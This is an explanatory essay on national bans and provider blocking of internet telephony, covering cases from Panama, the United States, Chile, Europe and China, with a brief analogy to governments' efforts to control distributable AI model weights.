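# National bans on internet telephony and what they show about controlling distributable software

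## How internet calls work and why states banned them

Internet telephony, or VoIP (voice over internet protocol), carries voice calls as packets of data over the internet or another data network. From the late 1990s, many states made it illegal or let their telephone companies block it, mostly to protect those companies' income from international calls. *Voice over Internet Protocol*, a 2009 discussion paper by Phillippa Biggs for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that 80 countries still had a ban in 2004. Some bans failed within weeks, while others have held for two decades. The programs for making these calls are easy to copy and often free, so the bans offer evidence on whether a state can control software that anyone can copy.

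Governments now face a version of that question with artificial intelligence. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers the model through its own service, so it can refuse customers or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, run and modify, and cannot recall the copies. Governments have tried to control AI with export controls, among other legal tools. These require a government licence to send specified goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. Any comparison has to allow for the fact that export controls govern what leaves a country, while bans on internet telephony govern what people inside it may use.

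### From voice to packets

On the traditional phone network, switches set up a circuit between two telephones and hold it open until someone hangs up. An internet call uses packets instead of a circuit. A computer turns the caller's voice into numbers, compresses them and divides the result into packets, each with a header giving its destination. Machines called routers pass the packets along, and each router has just enough information to choose where to send a packet next. The ITU's *Report of the Secretary-General on IP Telephony* (2001) explains that packets from a single sentence may take quite different routes. The receiving program puts them back in order, holds them briefly to even out differences in arrival time, and plays the sound.

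The main weakness of internet calls was delay. An ITU standard of the time treated a one-way delay of up to 150 milliseconds as acceptable for most uses and anything above 400 as unacceptable for general network planning. The public internet did not guarantee that calls would stay within either limit. The ITU's *IP Telephony* (2000) reports that a web request traced from Switzerland to Uganda made 16 hops and crossed the Atlantic twice. Home connections were also slow. A call takes about 32 kilobits a second by Biggs's figures, which is more than half of what a mid-1990s modem could carry.

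Bad sound kept many customers away from internet calls. The calls were a voice service but travelled as data, in packets that routers handled like any others. This created a legal difficulty because most countries regulated voice services closely and data networks hardly at all.

### Three kinds of call

The oldest kind of internet call runs from computer to computer. From about 1994, two people who had the same program and were online at the same time could talk while paying only for their internet connections. Home computers usually received a new internet address each time they dialled in, so most programs relied on a sign-in server, which recorded who was online and at what address. The calls used the phone network only when people connected to the internet over a phone line, as many did.

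Computer-to-phone calls followed around 1996. The caller still used a program, but the packets went to a gateway, which passes calls between the internet and the phone network, and from there to an ordinary telephone. The person called needed no computer. Dialpad, an American company, made this kind of call famous in October 1999 by offering it free to any telephone in the United States. Delivering a call there cost a few cents a minute, which advertising could cover, and within about six months Dialpad had more than six million registered users.

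By 1997 companies were also selling phone-to-phone calls. The customer dialled a local access number, typed in a code from a prepaid card, heard a second dial tone and dialled the number abroad. One gateway turned the call into packets and another, near the person called, turned the packets back into a call. Many customers did not know that their calls travelled over the internet or a private data network.

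Each kind of call depends on different things, and each of those is a possible control point. A control point is a place that software, traffic, equipment or payments must pass through and where an authority can stop them.

| What the call depends on | Computer to computer | Computer to phone | Phone to phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Both users need it | The caller needs it | Neither user needs one |
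| Sign-in server | Usually, so that users can find each other | Usually, to check the caller's account | No; the provider checks a card code or phone account |
| Network path | Internet access at both ends | Internet access at the caller's end and a link to the gateway | A data link between two gateways |
| Gateway | None | One, usually in the country called | One at each end |
| Phone number | None | The number called | The number called and often a local access number |
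| Payment | Usually none | Prepaid credit, or advertising instead | Prepaid card or phone bill |

The program is the hardest of these to control, because anyone with a copy can make more. The network path looks easier, because internet providers need licences and have offices. A provider can use port blocking, which drops all traffic addressed to the numbered channels a program normally uses. Biggs notes that Skype, a popular calling program, got round such filters by encrypting its calls and varying its ports. To stop it, a provider had to examine every packet crossing its network, a technique called deep packet inspection.

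In January 2000, under pressure from the ministry, Nepal's regulator ordered internet providers to block Dialpad, although it thought internet calls were almost impossible to block. Nepal allowed licensed companies to send faxes over the internet, and, according to the ITU, providers could hardly tell an incoming fax from an incoming voice call. Some cybercafés kept advertising internet calls on their websites.

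The location of a control point matters as much as its existence. A Nepali who called New York through Dialpad used a gateway in the United States, where Nepal's government had no authority. The ITU observed that providers of computer-based calls often did not need to be in the caller's country, while regulators could usually regulate only companies in their own. Calls into Nepal did need a gateway there, but the ITU judged them harder to detect and block than outgoing calls, because a gateway fits in any room with a data link and some phone lines. One person told ITU researchers about an offer of tens of thousands of dollars for the use of a locked room to house a gateway.

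### What an international call was worth

A room was worth that much only because incoming calls were valuable. When someone in New York called Cairo, the American company billed the caller and the Egyptian company delivered the call to the recipient's phone, which is called termination. The two companies negotiated an "accounting rate" per minute. Whichever company sent more minutes than it received paid the other half the accounting rate, known as the settlement rate, for each excess minute.

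In 2000 the settlement rate between the United States and Egypt was 45 US cents a minute. If American companies sent 100 minutes of calls to Egypt and received 20, they would owe for the difference of 80 minutes, or $36. Moving ten outgoing minutes to another route would reduce this to $31.50. Because Americans called Egypt far more than Egyptians called the United States, each minute that an American company kept off the official route saved it the full 45 cents.

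In October 2000 Arbinet, an exchange where companies traded call minutes wholesale, offered delivery in Cairo by an unofficial route for 25.9 cents a minute, according to the ITU. An American company paid 45 cents a minute in settlement by the official route. The gap was wider for callers in Egypt. A call to the United States cost them 95 cents a minute over the phone network and 21.6 cents over an internet service that the state operator, Telecom Egypt, had itself begun to sell.

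These retail prices give only an upper limit on what the calls cost to provide. Unless Telecom Egypt was selling at a loss, carrying the call over the internet, delivering it in the United States and paying everyone involved cost no more than 21.6 cents a minute. The limit was lower in Singapore. The ITU recorded that SingTel, the main operator there, launched an internet-based service in August 2000 at 11 US cents a minute to the United States, almost half its normal charge.

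Internet calls were cheaper partly because of the technology and partly because they avoided settlement payments. In one academic comparison from 1998, internet telephony was 38 per cent cheaper to provide than traditional telephony, and the British company Cable & Wireless expected to cut its costs by three quarters. Phone companies could make the same savings by moving their own networks to packets, and many did. An outsider using the internet could also skip the settlement payment and pay close to the price of a local call. The ITU estimated that in the late 1990s, for example, a competitor could have a call delivered over BT's network in Glasgow for about one US cent a minute.

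Rich and poor countries disagreed about how far settlement rates exceeded cost. The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies, set benchmarks of 15 to 23 cents a minute, depending on a country's income and stage of development. An ITU working group used rates that companies had agreed to as the basis for its own proposal of 6 to 44 cents. The highest figure was for countries with the fewest telephones, which had the least traffic over which to spread their costs. The ITU's *Direction of Traffic, 1999* (1999) concluded that the true costs "will probably never be known". Still, the rates in 1997 exceeded both scales in many countries. American companies paid $1.00 a minute to Pakistan and 71 cents to India.

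Net settlements made up a large part of some countries' telephone revenue. Pakistan took in an estimated $500 million net in 1997 and India $600 million. Senegal and Sri Lanka drew more than 30 per cent of their telecommunications revenue from net settlements. In Nepal, the state operator earned 29 per cent of its 1997–98 revenue from settlements and another 30 per cent from charging its own customers for calls abroad, and internet calls threatened both.

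### Why states banned internet calls

Revenue was the motive officials stated most plainly. When the ITU's governing council discussed internet telephony in July 2000, a member from a developing country called the issue a matter of survival and said it was time "to put out the fire". The incumbent (the established telephone company) was often state-owned, so the treasury shared its losses. Some governments allowed outgoing internet calls, which spared them settlement payments, but insisted on the full rate for incoming calls.

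Other governments had already sold the right to carry international calls and had to honour the sale. Poland at first treated internet telephony as illegal competition with its incumbent, whose monopoly on international calls was due to last until 2003. The Czech regulator suspended a mobile company's internet calling service in November 1998 after the incumbent complained, then changed its policy the following year. In Hungary, the incumbent, Matav, held exclusive rights to international voice calls until the end of 2001, so in 1999 the regulator licensed internet calls on condition that their quality was lower. Providers had to ensure an average delay of at least 250 milliseconds, could not guarantee packet loss below 1 per cent, and had to tell customers about the poorer quality. At least 14 companies took up licences on those terms. Biggs suggests that Egypt may have been slow to legalise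 internet calls for households partly because it wanted to keep a second operator's licence, not yet sold, attractive to buyers.

The public-interest case for the bans rested on universal service, the policy of extending telephones to people and places that are unprofitable to serve. Operators charged well above cost for international calls and used some of the profit to hold down the price of local service and build new lines. The argument was that without this profit, villages would wait longer for a telephone. The sums were large enough to make this plausible. At least $40 billion flowed to developing countries through settlements between 1993 and 1998. By the ITU's calculation, that was enough to install about 45 million lines if the operators had spent all of it on them.

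A commenter on an early draft of the 2001 report objected that one should not take for granted that high international prices pay for networks at all. The draft survives on the ITU's website with the commenter's objections written into it. The commenter, who was plainly on the side of the internet companies, added that cheap calls might themselves bring more people into contact, and that traffic would keep leaving the official route as long as prices stayed above cost, whatever the law on internet calls. The point about spending is strong, because a figure for money received does not show where the money went. A state that wanted to defend its ban on these grounds also needed to produce a figure for what was spent on networks.

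Tax is harder to separate from the other motives, partly because a government that owns the phone company can take its share as profit. Settlements also brought in foreign currency, and in 2007 the ITU still described their decline as a loss of foreign exchange for developing countries. Revenue can also be a reason to legalise internet calls. A parliamentary committee in Bangladesh recommended doing so to let the government earn more from them.

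Interception is another concern. A phone company can tap a circuit at its own exchange, but Biggs notes that lawful interception is more difficult when a call travels as packets. If the call is encrypted and the company that runs the service is abroad, the police may have nobody to serve with an order. Bangladesh's state operator wanted all internet calls to pass through a common monitoring platform, citing national security and the need to check providers' revenues.

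A state's motive affects how much its ban has to cover. If it wants to protect its termination fees, it can concentrate on calls that end at a telephone and tolerate many calls between computers, much of which, the ITU thought, would never have taken place at phone-network prices. Computer-to-computer calls matter most to a state that wants to listen in, but they have no gateway to seize, no phone number to cut off and usually no payment to trace.

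### How much revenue did internet calls take?

Ghana Telecom's revenue from international calls fell from $42 million in 1998 to $14.4 million in 2002, a drop of about two thirds. Revenue at FINTEL, the only company licensed to carry calls in and out of Fiji, fell from 83 million Fijian dollars in 2000 to 50.1 million in 2004. Biggs reports both as cases where revenue declined as the use of internet calls grew. Worried ministers would have seen figures like these.

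These figures do not isolate the effect of internet calls. In Ghana, industry experts cited by Biggs also blamed email, text messages and instant messaging. The average settlement rate worldwide was also falling, by 14 per cent a year in 1997–98. If Ghana Telecom's income per minute had fallen at that pace for four years, its revenue would have dropped by 45 per cent without any calls moving to the internet. Ghana's own rates may have moved differently, but the calculation illustrates how much of the decline could have had another cause. Companies could also avoid settlement without the internet, for example by sending calls through a third country with a lower rate. The ITU held that net settlement payments, which had been declining since the mid-1990s, would arguably have declined even without internet telephony.

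New Caledonia seems to show the opposite of Ghana. Its incumbent, OPT, introduced its own internet calling service in November 2006, after legal challenges involving a local internet provider, and Biggs writes that international revenue "barely diminished" in 2006 and 2007. But OPT's annual reports, summarised in the same paper, show that revenue from external calls fell by 14.6 per cent in 2006. Total fixed-line revenue fell by only about 1 per cent between 2005 and 2007, because income from subscriptions and installations made up the difference. The summary attributes the fall in external revenue to the new service, which is hard to believe because the service was open for only the last six weeks of the year. The larger shift came in October 2008, when the financial crisis led customers to look for cheaper calls and traffic on the ordinary international service dropped by 20 per cent.

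In Bahrain, internet calls took 60 per cent of all international minutes, and about 40 per cent of the revenue, over the four and a half years to July 2008. The incumbent, Batelco, lost market share, but people made so many more calls that the total market kept growing, and Batelco soon started an internet service itself. So a company can lose many minutes to the internet without the country's telephone business shrinking, if lower prices bring in enough new calls. Ghana and Fiji may have lacked that growth, or it may have been in traffic that never appeared in the incumbents' accounts.

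The ITU's surveys of 1999 and 2000 listed Ghana among the countries that reserved some internet services for existing licence-holders, in Ghana's case until 2003. If the restriction covered voice calls, as it did in most of the countries surveyed, then Ghana Telecom lost two thirds of its international revenue while the restriction was in force. Either people were making internet calls anyway, or the revenue fell for reasons that a ban on internet calls could not have addressed.

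## Blocking by phone companies: Panama, the United States and Europe

Many of the phone companies that lost calls to the internet also sold the connections that carried those calls, so they could themselves try to stop the calls. Port blocking was the easiest way, since it only required changing a router's settings. In some countries the regulator ordered the blocking, in others it made the company stop, and in Panama it did both within four years.

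### Panama's 24 ports

Cable & Wireless Panama, the incumbent phone company, held exclusive rights to local, national and international calls until the end of 2002. In 1998 a consultant advised the American network equipment maker Cisco that carrying voice over the internet in Panama would violate those rights and could bring a fine of up to $1 million. The consultant added that the regulator and the phone company both knew how hard it was to track violators. The journalist Declan McCullagh published the advice in *Cisco analysis of Panama's Internet telephony regulations* (2002).

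On 25 October 2002, less than ten weeks before the exclusive rights expired, the regulator tried to stop the violators through their internet providers. Its Resolution JD-3576 gave every provider in the country five days to block 24 UDP ports. Scott Bradner wrote in *A Panamanian Platypus* (2002) that Cable & Wireless had prodded the government into it. In the resolution, the regulator also gave the reason that people who called over the internet avoided the tax on international calls.

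Each packet carries the address of its destination machine and a port, which is a number from 0 to 65,535 that identifies the program on that machine that should receive the packet. UDP, the user datagram protocol, sends packets without checking that they arrive. This suits speech, because a packet sent a second time would usually arrive too late to play. Dialpad, Net2Phone and Microsoft's NetMeeting all used ports on Panama's list.

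Port blocking is weak because port numbers are mostly convention. A program and the server it connects to must use the same number, but it can be almost any number, and a company that controls both can change it. Bradner expected the Panamanian block to achieve little for this reason. The regulator had foreseen the problem and told providers to block any other port that callers might use in future. A Panamanian consultant quoted by McCullagh (2002), in *Panama requires ISPs to block Internet telephony*, pointed out that this could eventually mean every UDP port. Opponents of the block were already asking for relay servers that would carry calls on ports too important to close. Port 53, for example, carries the requests that turn a website's name into an address, and a provider that closed it would cut its customers off from most of the web.

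Even the original 24 ports had other uses. When a computer looks up a website's address, it picks a port to send the request from, and the answer comes back to the same port. If the computer picked one of the 24, the answer would never arrive. Steve Langasek, a programmer who wrote to McCullagh, listed clock synchronisation, streaming audio and video, and a widely used log-in system among the other services at risk. He also corrected an early report that the block would disable telnet, a program that controls a distant computer and does not use UDP.

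Langasek was probably too pessimistic in thinking that almost every machine exchanging traffic with Panama would need new software to avoid the 24 blocked ports. Windows computers of the time picked their temporary ports from a range of about 4,000, which included five of the blocked ones. If they picked each port equally often, about one request in 800 would have gone unanswered, and most programs would have asked again. The damage would have been hard to notice, and few users would have known what caused it. Companies with lawful internal phone systems that ran over the internet had more to lose, because the block applied to their calls too.

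The block would also have done damage outside Panama. Many undersea cables land there, so traffic between other countries passes through. Providers had to install the block on every router that linked their network to another, and the consultant interpreted this requirement as covering packets that were only crossing the country. A call between Colombia and the United States could therefore have failed because of Panama's monopoly. David Reed, a computer scientist who had helped to design UDP, objected that routers were supposed to read only a packet's address, and that a network whose routers also inspected ports was no longer the internet.

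### What ended the block

The Supreme Court suspended the resolution on 25 November 2002, a month after the regulator issued it. The regulator, the Autoridad Nacional de los Servicios Publicos, replied to a complaint by VoIP companies in *Comments on Remarks made to Office of the United States Trade Representative*, where it said the ports had stayed open since the suspension.

If every provider met the five-day deadline, the block was in force for 26 days, which left little time for evasion to matter. Over a longer period, new port numbers and relay servers would probably have made it less effective, as Bradner expected, but the court acted before this could be tested.

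The exclusive rights had 36 days left when the court intervened. Their expiry removed the main reason for the block. The regulator could still have tried to block unlicensed sellers, because from 2003 a company still needed a concession, a form of licence, to sell calls in Panama, but it did not. The regulator's explanation is that competition lowered prices and customers lost interest in unlicensed services. It gave no figures, however, and Cable & Wireless evidently still thought internet calls worth blocking in 2006. Most likely, the court ended the block and the expiry of the monopoly kept it from coming back.

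The government found another way to collect its tax. The VON Coalition (2006), a lobby group for VoIP companies, complained that from January 2004 Panama charged 12 per cent on internet calls. The regulator replied that the tax covered all international calls, whatever the technology, and had replaced a flat charge of one dollar a call. The 12 per cent tax lapsed with a tax reform in 2005. Such a tax is hard to collect from a foreign company with no office in the country, but it meant Panama could have a policy on internet calls without blocking them.

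### Cable & Wireless blocks on its own

On 20 May 2006 Cable & Wireless began blocking internet calls again, this time without being ordered to. According to the VON Coalition, the company gave its broadband customers no notice and at first denied the blocking. It then argued that it owned the network and that its contracts forbade customers to send voice over the internet. The company had sued a VoIP provider on similar grounds in February 2005, claiming that the provider needed permission to serve Cable & Wireless's broadband customers.

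Cable & Wireless had also changed its method and now blocked the internet addresses of particular VoIP services. A provider could not get around this by changing ports, because the router dropped everything sent to the provider's servers. It had to move to new addresses or send its traffic through a relay, and Cable & Wireless could then block those addresses too. Blocking by address also disrupts other programs less, if the servers handle only calls.

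The regulator had ordered a much broader block in 2002, but on 8 June 2006, 19 days after Cable & Wireless began blocking, it told the company to stop. The regulator later reported that no addresses remained blocked. Cable & Wireless had much the same interest in stopping the calls as in 2002, but it no longer had an exclusive right for the regulator to defend.

### Madison River

In the best-known American case, a few hundred Vonage customers' phones stopped working. Vonage supplied an adapter that let an ordinary telephone make calls over a broadband connection. Krim reported in *Phone Company Settles in Blocking of Internet Calls* (2005) that services of this kind offered unlimited local and long-distance calls for as little as $20 a month. The customers bought their broadband from Madison River Communications, a rural phone company based in North Carolina, which could lose a telephone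 customer each time someone switched to Vonage.

Early in 2005 one of the customers worked out that Madison River was blocking ports. Vonage sent one of its engineers and an outside engineer to confirm it. Chris Murray, who handled government relations for Vonage, told eWeek that the block probably affected 200 to 300 customers. The engineers found that Madison River had closed the ports for SIP, the protocol Vonage used to set up calls, but had left file-sharing ports open. File sharing put far more traffic on a network than voice did, so one would expect a company trying to relieve congestion to start with those ports.

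Vonage avoided the block by moving the calls to other ports, which Murray described as a manual fix that took a lot of time. The episode is some of the clearest evidence on how well port blocking works. Bradner was right that a provider could change ports, but the change was slow for Vonage even with a few hundred customers, and Madison River could have blocked the new ports too. Vonage also complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

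The FCC wrote to Madison River on 11 February, and the two sides settled on 3 March. Under the FCC's *Consent Decree* (2005), Madison River agreed to pay $15,000 and not to block ports used for VoIP "or otherwise prevent customers from using VoIP applications". The FCC did not find that the company had broken the law. The agreement bound only Madison River and would expire after 30 months, or sooner if a new law or rule settled whether such blocking was legal.

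Madison River had 234,204 connections, according to Network Computing's *FCC Fines N.Car. Provider $15K For Blocking Vonage* (2005), so the payment came to about six cents for each. The sum is unlikely to have deterred other phone companies, although the publicity and the speed of the inquiry may have. InternetNews reported in *It's Degrading* that Vonage and another VoIP company, Nuvio, had complained in the previous six months about other providers that blocked calls or made them sound worse. Deliberately degrading calls is much harder to prove than blocking them, because a closed port fails every test, while poor sound may have many causes.

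### Telefónica's contracts in Chile

Telefónica's Chilean company, then called CTC, sold broadband wholesale to independent internet providers. From about 2000, its contracts forbade them to offer internet calls over those connections without its permission. The VON Coalition reported that CTC also blocked the ports used for internet calls. Voissnet, a small VoIP company, took CTC to Chile's competition tribunal, and the state competition prosecutor brought its own case in 2005.

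CTC argued in its defence that revenue from calls paid for the network. The state had set CTC's telephone tariffs by assuming a certain volume of calls. If those calls moved to the internet, CTC said, the local network could no longer cover its costs, and Voissnet would be using lines it had not paid to build. Voissnet answered that it did pay to use the network. The tribunal found no economic evidence that justified the ban, even as a way to protect CTC's investment.

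In October 2006 the tribunal fined the company 581 million pesos, about $1 million (MercoPress, *Chile legalizes internet telephony in landmark decision*, 2006), and ordered it to remove the terms from its contracts. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in *Sentencia Rol N° 6236 06* (2007) but cut the fine by nearly two thirds, because the tribunal had exceeded the maximum in force when CTC signed the contracts.

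Meanwhile, Chile's telecommunications regulator had charged Voissnet in December 2003 with running a public phone service without a concession. The Supreme Court held that the competition tribunal had no authority to decide whether internet calls needed a concession, and struck out the part of the tribunal's ruling that addressed the question. Voissnet therefore won the right to reach CTC's broadband customers, but whether it needed a concession remained unsettled.

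The victory was worth less than it looked because, from 2006 to 2010, Telefónica sold broadband only in a package with a phone line and call minutes. The telephone part in effect had a negative price, so customers had little reason to pay Voissnet for calls, and Telefónica could keep a rival out without interfering with any traffic. The tribunal fined Telefónica again in 2010, more than three times as much as the first time before the Supreme Court's reduction. In *Voissnet con Telefónica Chile S.A* (2021), the Supreme Court awarded Voissnet 1.66 billion pesos for lost profits, more than a decade after the packages ended.

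### Mobile operators in Europe

European mobile operators restricted internet calls more openly, usually in the terms of their cheaper plans. T-Mobile in Germany barred Skype on the iPhone in 2009, then began charging extra to allow internet calls. In 2011 the Dutch operator KPN announced plans to charge more for using internet calling and messaging apps, and the outcry helped bring about the first net neutrality law in the European Union. Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should treat all traffic alike, whatever program or company it comes from.

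In December 2011, the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC) and the European Commission sent operators a questionnaire to find out how common such restrictions were. BEREC's *A view of traffic management and other practices resulting in restrictions* (2012) gives the results for 266 fixed and 115 mobile operators in 32 countries. Most VoIP restrictions were on mobile networks, and 28 of the 115 mobile operators reported one.

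Those operators restricted internet calls for at least 21 per cent of mobile internet users. At least 61 per cent of users faced no restriction, and for the other 18 per cent the answers were too vague to tell, so the true share was between 21 and 39 per cent. BEREC urged "extreme caution" with any absolute figure because some operators had declined to give their subscriber numbers. BEREC also left out 33 companies that resold service on other operators' networks, some of which seemed to have stricter terms than those networks.

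In 44 per cent of the survey's mobile VoIP cases, or about 12 operators, the restriction existed only in the contract. Customers had agreed not to make internet calls, but nothing in the network stopped them. Operators that enforced the rule typically used deep packet inspection, and even then some calls got through.

A shortage of capacity does not easily explain these restrictions. At Biggs's figure of 32 kilobits a second, a call uses about 14 megabytes an hour in each direction, and 83 per cent of mobile operators already limited how much data a customer could use. Operators that restricted file sharing often did so only at busy times. They more likely singled out voice to protect the price of ordinary calls, although the survey's published totals do not separate the operators' stated reasons.

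The European Union restricted such blocking through Regulation 2015/2120, its open internet regulation, which applied from 30 April 2016. Internet providers must treat all traffic equally and may not block or slow particular applications except to comply with the law, protect the security of the network or deal with exceptional or temporary congestion. Agreements on price or other conditions also may not limit customers' right to use the applications of their choice. Almost half of the mobile restrictions on VoIP that BEREC had found were contractual, with no technical blocking, so a rule against technical blocking alone would have missed them.

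### With and without the regulator's backing

Regulators could easily stop Madison River and Cable & Wireless from blocking internet calls because each company was under a regulator's authority and could lift its block by changing its settings. The FCC stopped Madison River within 20 days of sending its first letter, and Panama's regulator acted within 19 days of the first blocked call. Neither regulator had to find the people making internet calls or win an argument about which programs they used.

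People harmed by Panama's 2002 order had to go to court because they could not expect help from the regulator that had issued it. The order bound every internet provider, so customers could not avoid it by switching. A company acting alone cannot block calls for that many customers unless it dominates the market, as Cable & Wireless did in Panamanian broadband. In 2006, the VON Coalition reported that Oman's phone company, Omantel, was blocking all VoIP services. Omantel was also the country's only internet provider, so customers there could not switch either.

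A regulator can also permit blocking without ordering it. In March 2006 Belize Telecommunications, the country's monopoly broadband provider, asked its regulator for permission to block VoIP and instant messaging, arguing that companies such as Vonage and Microsoft had no licence in Belize. Customers were furious, and the regulator held a public forum. In June it decided that licensed internet providers could sell internet calls, but it let broadband providers block or degrade other companies' calls if they gave notice.

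Net neutrality rules, such as the law Chile adopted in 2010, bar phone companies from blocking internet calls even where a regulator would allow it, but the rules can be reversed. In the United States, the FCC adopted rules in 2010 and again in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, before a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Such rules also do little to stop a government from having the calls blocked. The EU's regulation lets providers block an application when national law or a public authority requires it, provided that the requirement is compatible with EU law.

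## Skype in China: from traffic filtering to removal from app stores

Madison River cut off Vonage by blocking the ports it used, and Cable & Wireless blocked the addresses of VoIP companies' servers. Neither method was well suited to blocking Skype, which appeared in 2003, because it varied its ports and its free calls did not pass through the company's servers. In China, carriers and ministries acted against Skype or services like it several times from 2005. In 2017 the government had app stores remove Skype, which did not require identifying its traffic.

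### A program with no fixed port

The creators of KaZaa, a file-sharing program, built Skype on the same peer-to-peer model, in which users' computers handle most of the tasks that a company's servers normally would. Skype's design was secret, so for *An Analysis of the Skype Peer-to-Peer Internet Telephony Protocol*, Baset and Schulzrinne (2004) inferred it from the program's network traffic. They installed Skype on two Windows computers, recorded what each sent and received, and repeated the tests behind a firewall.

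Skype chose a port at random when someone installed it, so a list of 24 ports like Panama's would have missed most copies. If a copy could not reach another Skype computer by UDP, it tried TCP, a protocol that checks that packets arrive. If that failed too, it tried ports 80 and 443, which carry ordinary and encrypted web pages and which no provider could close without blocking the web. Signing in still worked behind a firewall that stopped all UDP packets, though it took about 34 seconds instead of three to seven.

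Blocking Skype by address was little more promising. Each copy of Skype joined the network through a "super node", another user's computer that had a public internet address and enough spare computing power and bandwidth. Users could not stop their machines from becoming super nodes. Each copy kept a list of up to 200 super nodes and switched to another when one disappeared. If both people in a call had public addresses, their computers exchanged packets directly. Otherwise the call usually went through a third user's computer. Anyone trying to block all these addresses would have had to keep updating the list as people switched their home computers on and off.

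The design had weak points. Every user had to sign in at a central server, which Baset and Schulzrinne traced to a single address in Denmark, and a new copy first connected through one of seven other machines. In 2004 a provider could probably have shut out new users by blocking those eight addresses, at least until Skype moved the machines. SkypeOut, the paid service for calling ordinary phones, also needed gateways, and researchers later found that these all used port 12340.

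### Recognising encrypted calls

Skype encrypted its calls, which hid the speech but left a trace of its own, because encrypted data looks random and most other data does not. Bonfiglio, Mellia and colleagues (2007), in *Revealing Skype Traffic*, used this to pick Skype calls out of everything else on a network. They examined flows, meaning streams of packets between the same two programs. From each packet in a flow they took the first eight bytes and divided them into 16 groups of four bits. Four bits can take 16 values, and in encrypted data each value should turn up about equally often. The chi-square statistic measures how far a group departs from this:

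χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − E)² / E

Here Oᵢ is the number of packets in which the group had value i, and E is the number expected if all values were equally likely. In a flow of 160 packets, E is 10. A random group scores about 15 on average, while a group that never changes scores 2,400. The researchers set the threshold at 150.

Skype's UDP packets had a recognisable mix of random and fixed bits. In a call between two computers, everything looked random except part of the third byte, which gave the message type. In a call to a phone, the first four bytes stayed the same and the rest looked random. Over TCP, the whole packet looked random, as in many other kinds of encrypted or compressed traffic.

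The researchers therefore added a second test, to detect speech. A voice program sends small packets at regular intervals, while a download arrives in bursts of large ones. The test compared the size and spacing of a flow's packets with what Skype's methods of compressing speech would produce. A flow had to pass both tests to count as a Skype call.

They tried the tests on 95 hours of traffic from their university campus and a day of traffic from FastWeb, an Italian internet provider, all recorded in 2006. To check the results for UDP, they used a more traditional form of deep packet inspection, which read the part of each packet that Skype could not fully encrypt. They also tracked how each computer behaved and checked the output by hand. These are the results for flows between two Skype users:

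| Network and test | Flows flagged | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Skype flows missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus, speech test only | 1,236 | 726 | 510 | 288 |
| Campus, both tests | 716 | 710 | 6 | 304 |
| FastWeb, speech test only | 27,437 | 50 | 27,387 | 15 |
| FastWeb, both tests | 51 | 49 | 2 | 16 |

The two tests together missed 30 per cent of the campus flows, but this figure overstates their errors. The inspection used to check them could not distinguish Skype calls from Skype video, chat or file transfers, which the speech test correctly rejected. For calls to phones, which could only be speech, the tests missed about 10 per cent on campus.

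False positives matter more to a provider, because each one is a customer's connection that it would cut by mistake. Most of the 27,387 wrongly flagged flows were phone calls that FastWeb carried over the internet for its own customers. If FastWeb had blocked every flow that passed the speech test, it would have cut more than 500 other flows for every Skype flow it stopped.

Using both tests removed nearly all of these errors, but detecting SkypeOut calls to phones was still a problem at FastWeb. Of the 163 flows the tests flagged as SkypeOut, 41 were something else. Those 41 were only 0.11 per cent of the traffic that was not SkypeOut, but they would have made up a quarter of what a filter blocked. The rarer the calls a provider is looking for, the larger the share of blocked traffic that is blocked by mistake, even with a good test.

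The tests also needed at least 100 packets, or about three seconds of speech, so a filter based on them would have let a call begin before cutting it off. Reading packet headers was easier to defeat because it failed when Skype used TCP or when the user had a VPN, an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere. It was also impractical on the main links between networks, where the packets of one conversation may take different routes. By 2007 an operator could recognise many Skype calls, but it needed equipment in the right places and had to accept that some customers would be angry.

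### The Shenzhen block

China first enforced its rules on internet calls that connected to the phone network. In 2003 the Ministry of Information Industry issued a catalogue of telecommunications services that did not cover calls from computers to phones. According to the VON Coalition, the ministry authorised only two companies, the state-controlled carriers China Telecom and China Netcom, to run trials of such calls in September 2005. Global Voices' *What happen to Skype in China* (2005) cited a Chinese report that six state-owned companies had permission, but that count may have included licences for other kinds of internet telephony.

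The same month, China Telecom's branch in Shenzhen, a city on the border with Hong Kong, blocked SkypeOut. Dickie's *China blocks Skype web phone service* reported that free calls between computers still worked and that Skype did not offer SkypeOut to users in mainland China. People there had evidently found ways to buy it anyway, and they had good reason to. According to Softpedia's *China Telecom Wants To Block Skype*, SkypeOut calls to major Western markets cost about 2.5 US cents a minute, compared with close to a dollar through China Telecom.

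China Telecom's spokesman did not comment on Shenzhen but said that the law allowed only limited trials by the two carriers. Staff at a service centre had instructions to tell customers that internet calls to phones were illegal under a 2004 regulation because they would "destroy market order". Neither the spokesman nor the staff cited security. The Register's *China blocks Skype, VoIP* (2005) also repeated a report that China Telecom was collecting the identities of people who tried to use SkypeOut. Collecting identities could have discouraged customers even where the filter missed their calls.

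How China Telecom blocked SkypeOut is uncertain, though the service's gateways would have been easy to find if they already used port 12340 in 2005. The trade site TMCnet reported that the company Verso had announced a trial of Skype-blocking technology with an unnamed Chinese operator, which TMCnet guessed was China Telecom.

The licensed carriers were slow to offer their own service. Kan Kaili, a director of the company China VoIP, told the press that by 2010 they had trials in only four cities. Tech Wire Asia's *China to go after Internet phone services* (2010) reported that hundreds of small companies had filled the gap. Even before the government turned to app stores, protecting the carriers was not the only reason for stopping internet calls. China VoIP's own subsidiary in Shandong province had lost its service for a time after riots in north-western China, and its chief executive called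 the block "a political need" in ITWeb's *VOIP ban hits China*.

### TOM-Skype

Skype reached most of its Chinese users through TOM Online, the majority partner in their joint venture. TOM Online began distributing a Chinese version called TOM-Skype in 2004. Researchers at the *USENIX Workshop on Free and Open Communications on the Internet (FOCI ’11)* explained that people in China who tried to download Skype were sent to TOM-Skype instead (summarised in Jones, 2011). This early form of control over distribution did not stop people from using Skype, but it determined which version most of them had.

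The version mattered because encryption protects a message only after it leaves the program. The program has to handle the plain text, and whoever supplies the program can make it censor or copy that text. Knockel, Crandall and Saia (2011), in *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures*, reverse-engineered several versions of TOM-Skype and found a list of forbidden words in each. The program also downloaded new lists from TOM's servers. When a chat message contained a listed word, the program could hide the message, and most versions also sent a copy to TOM.

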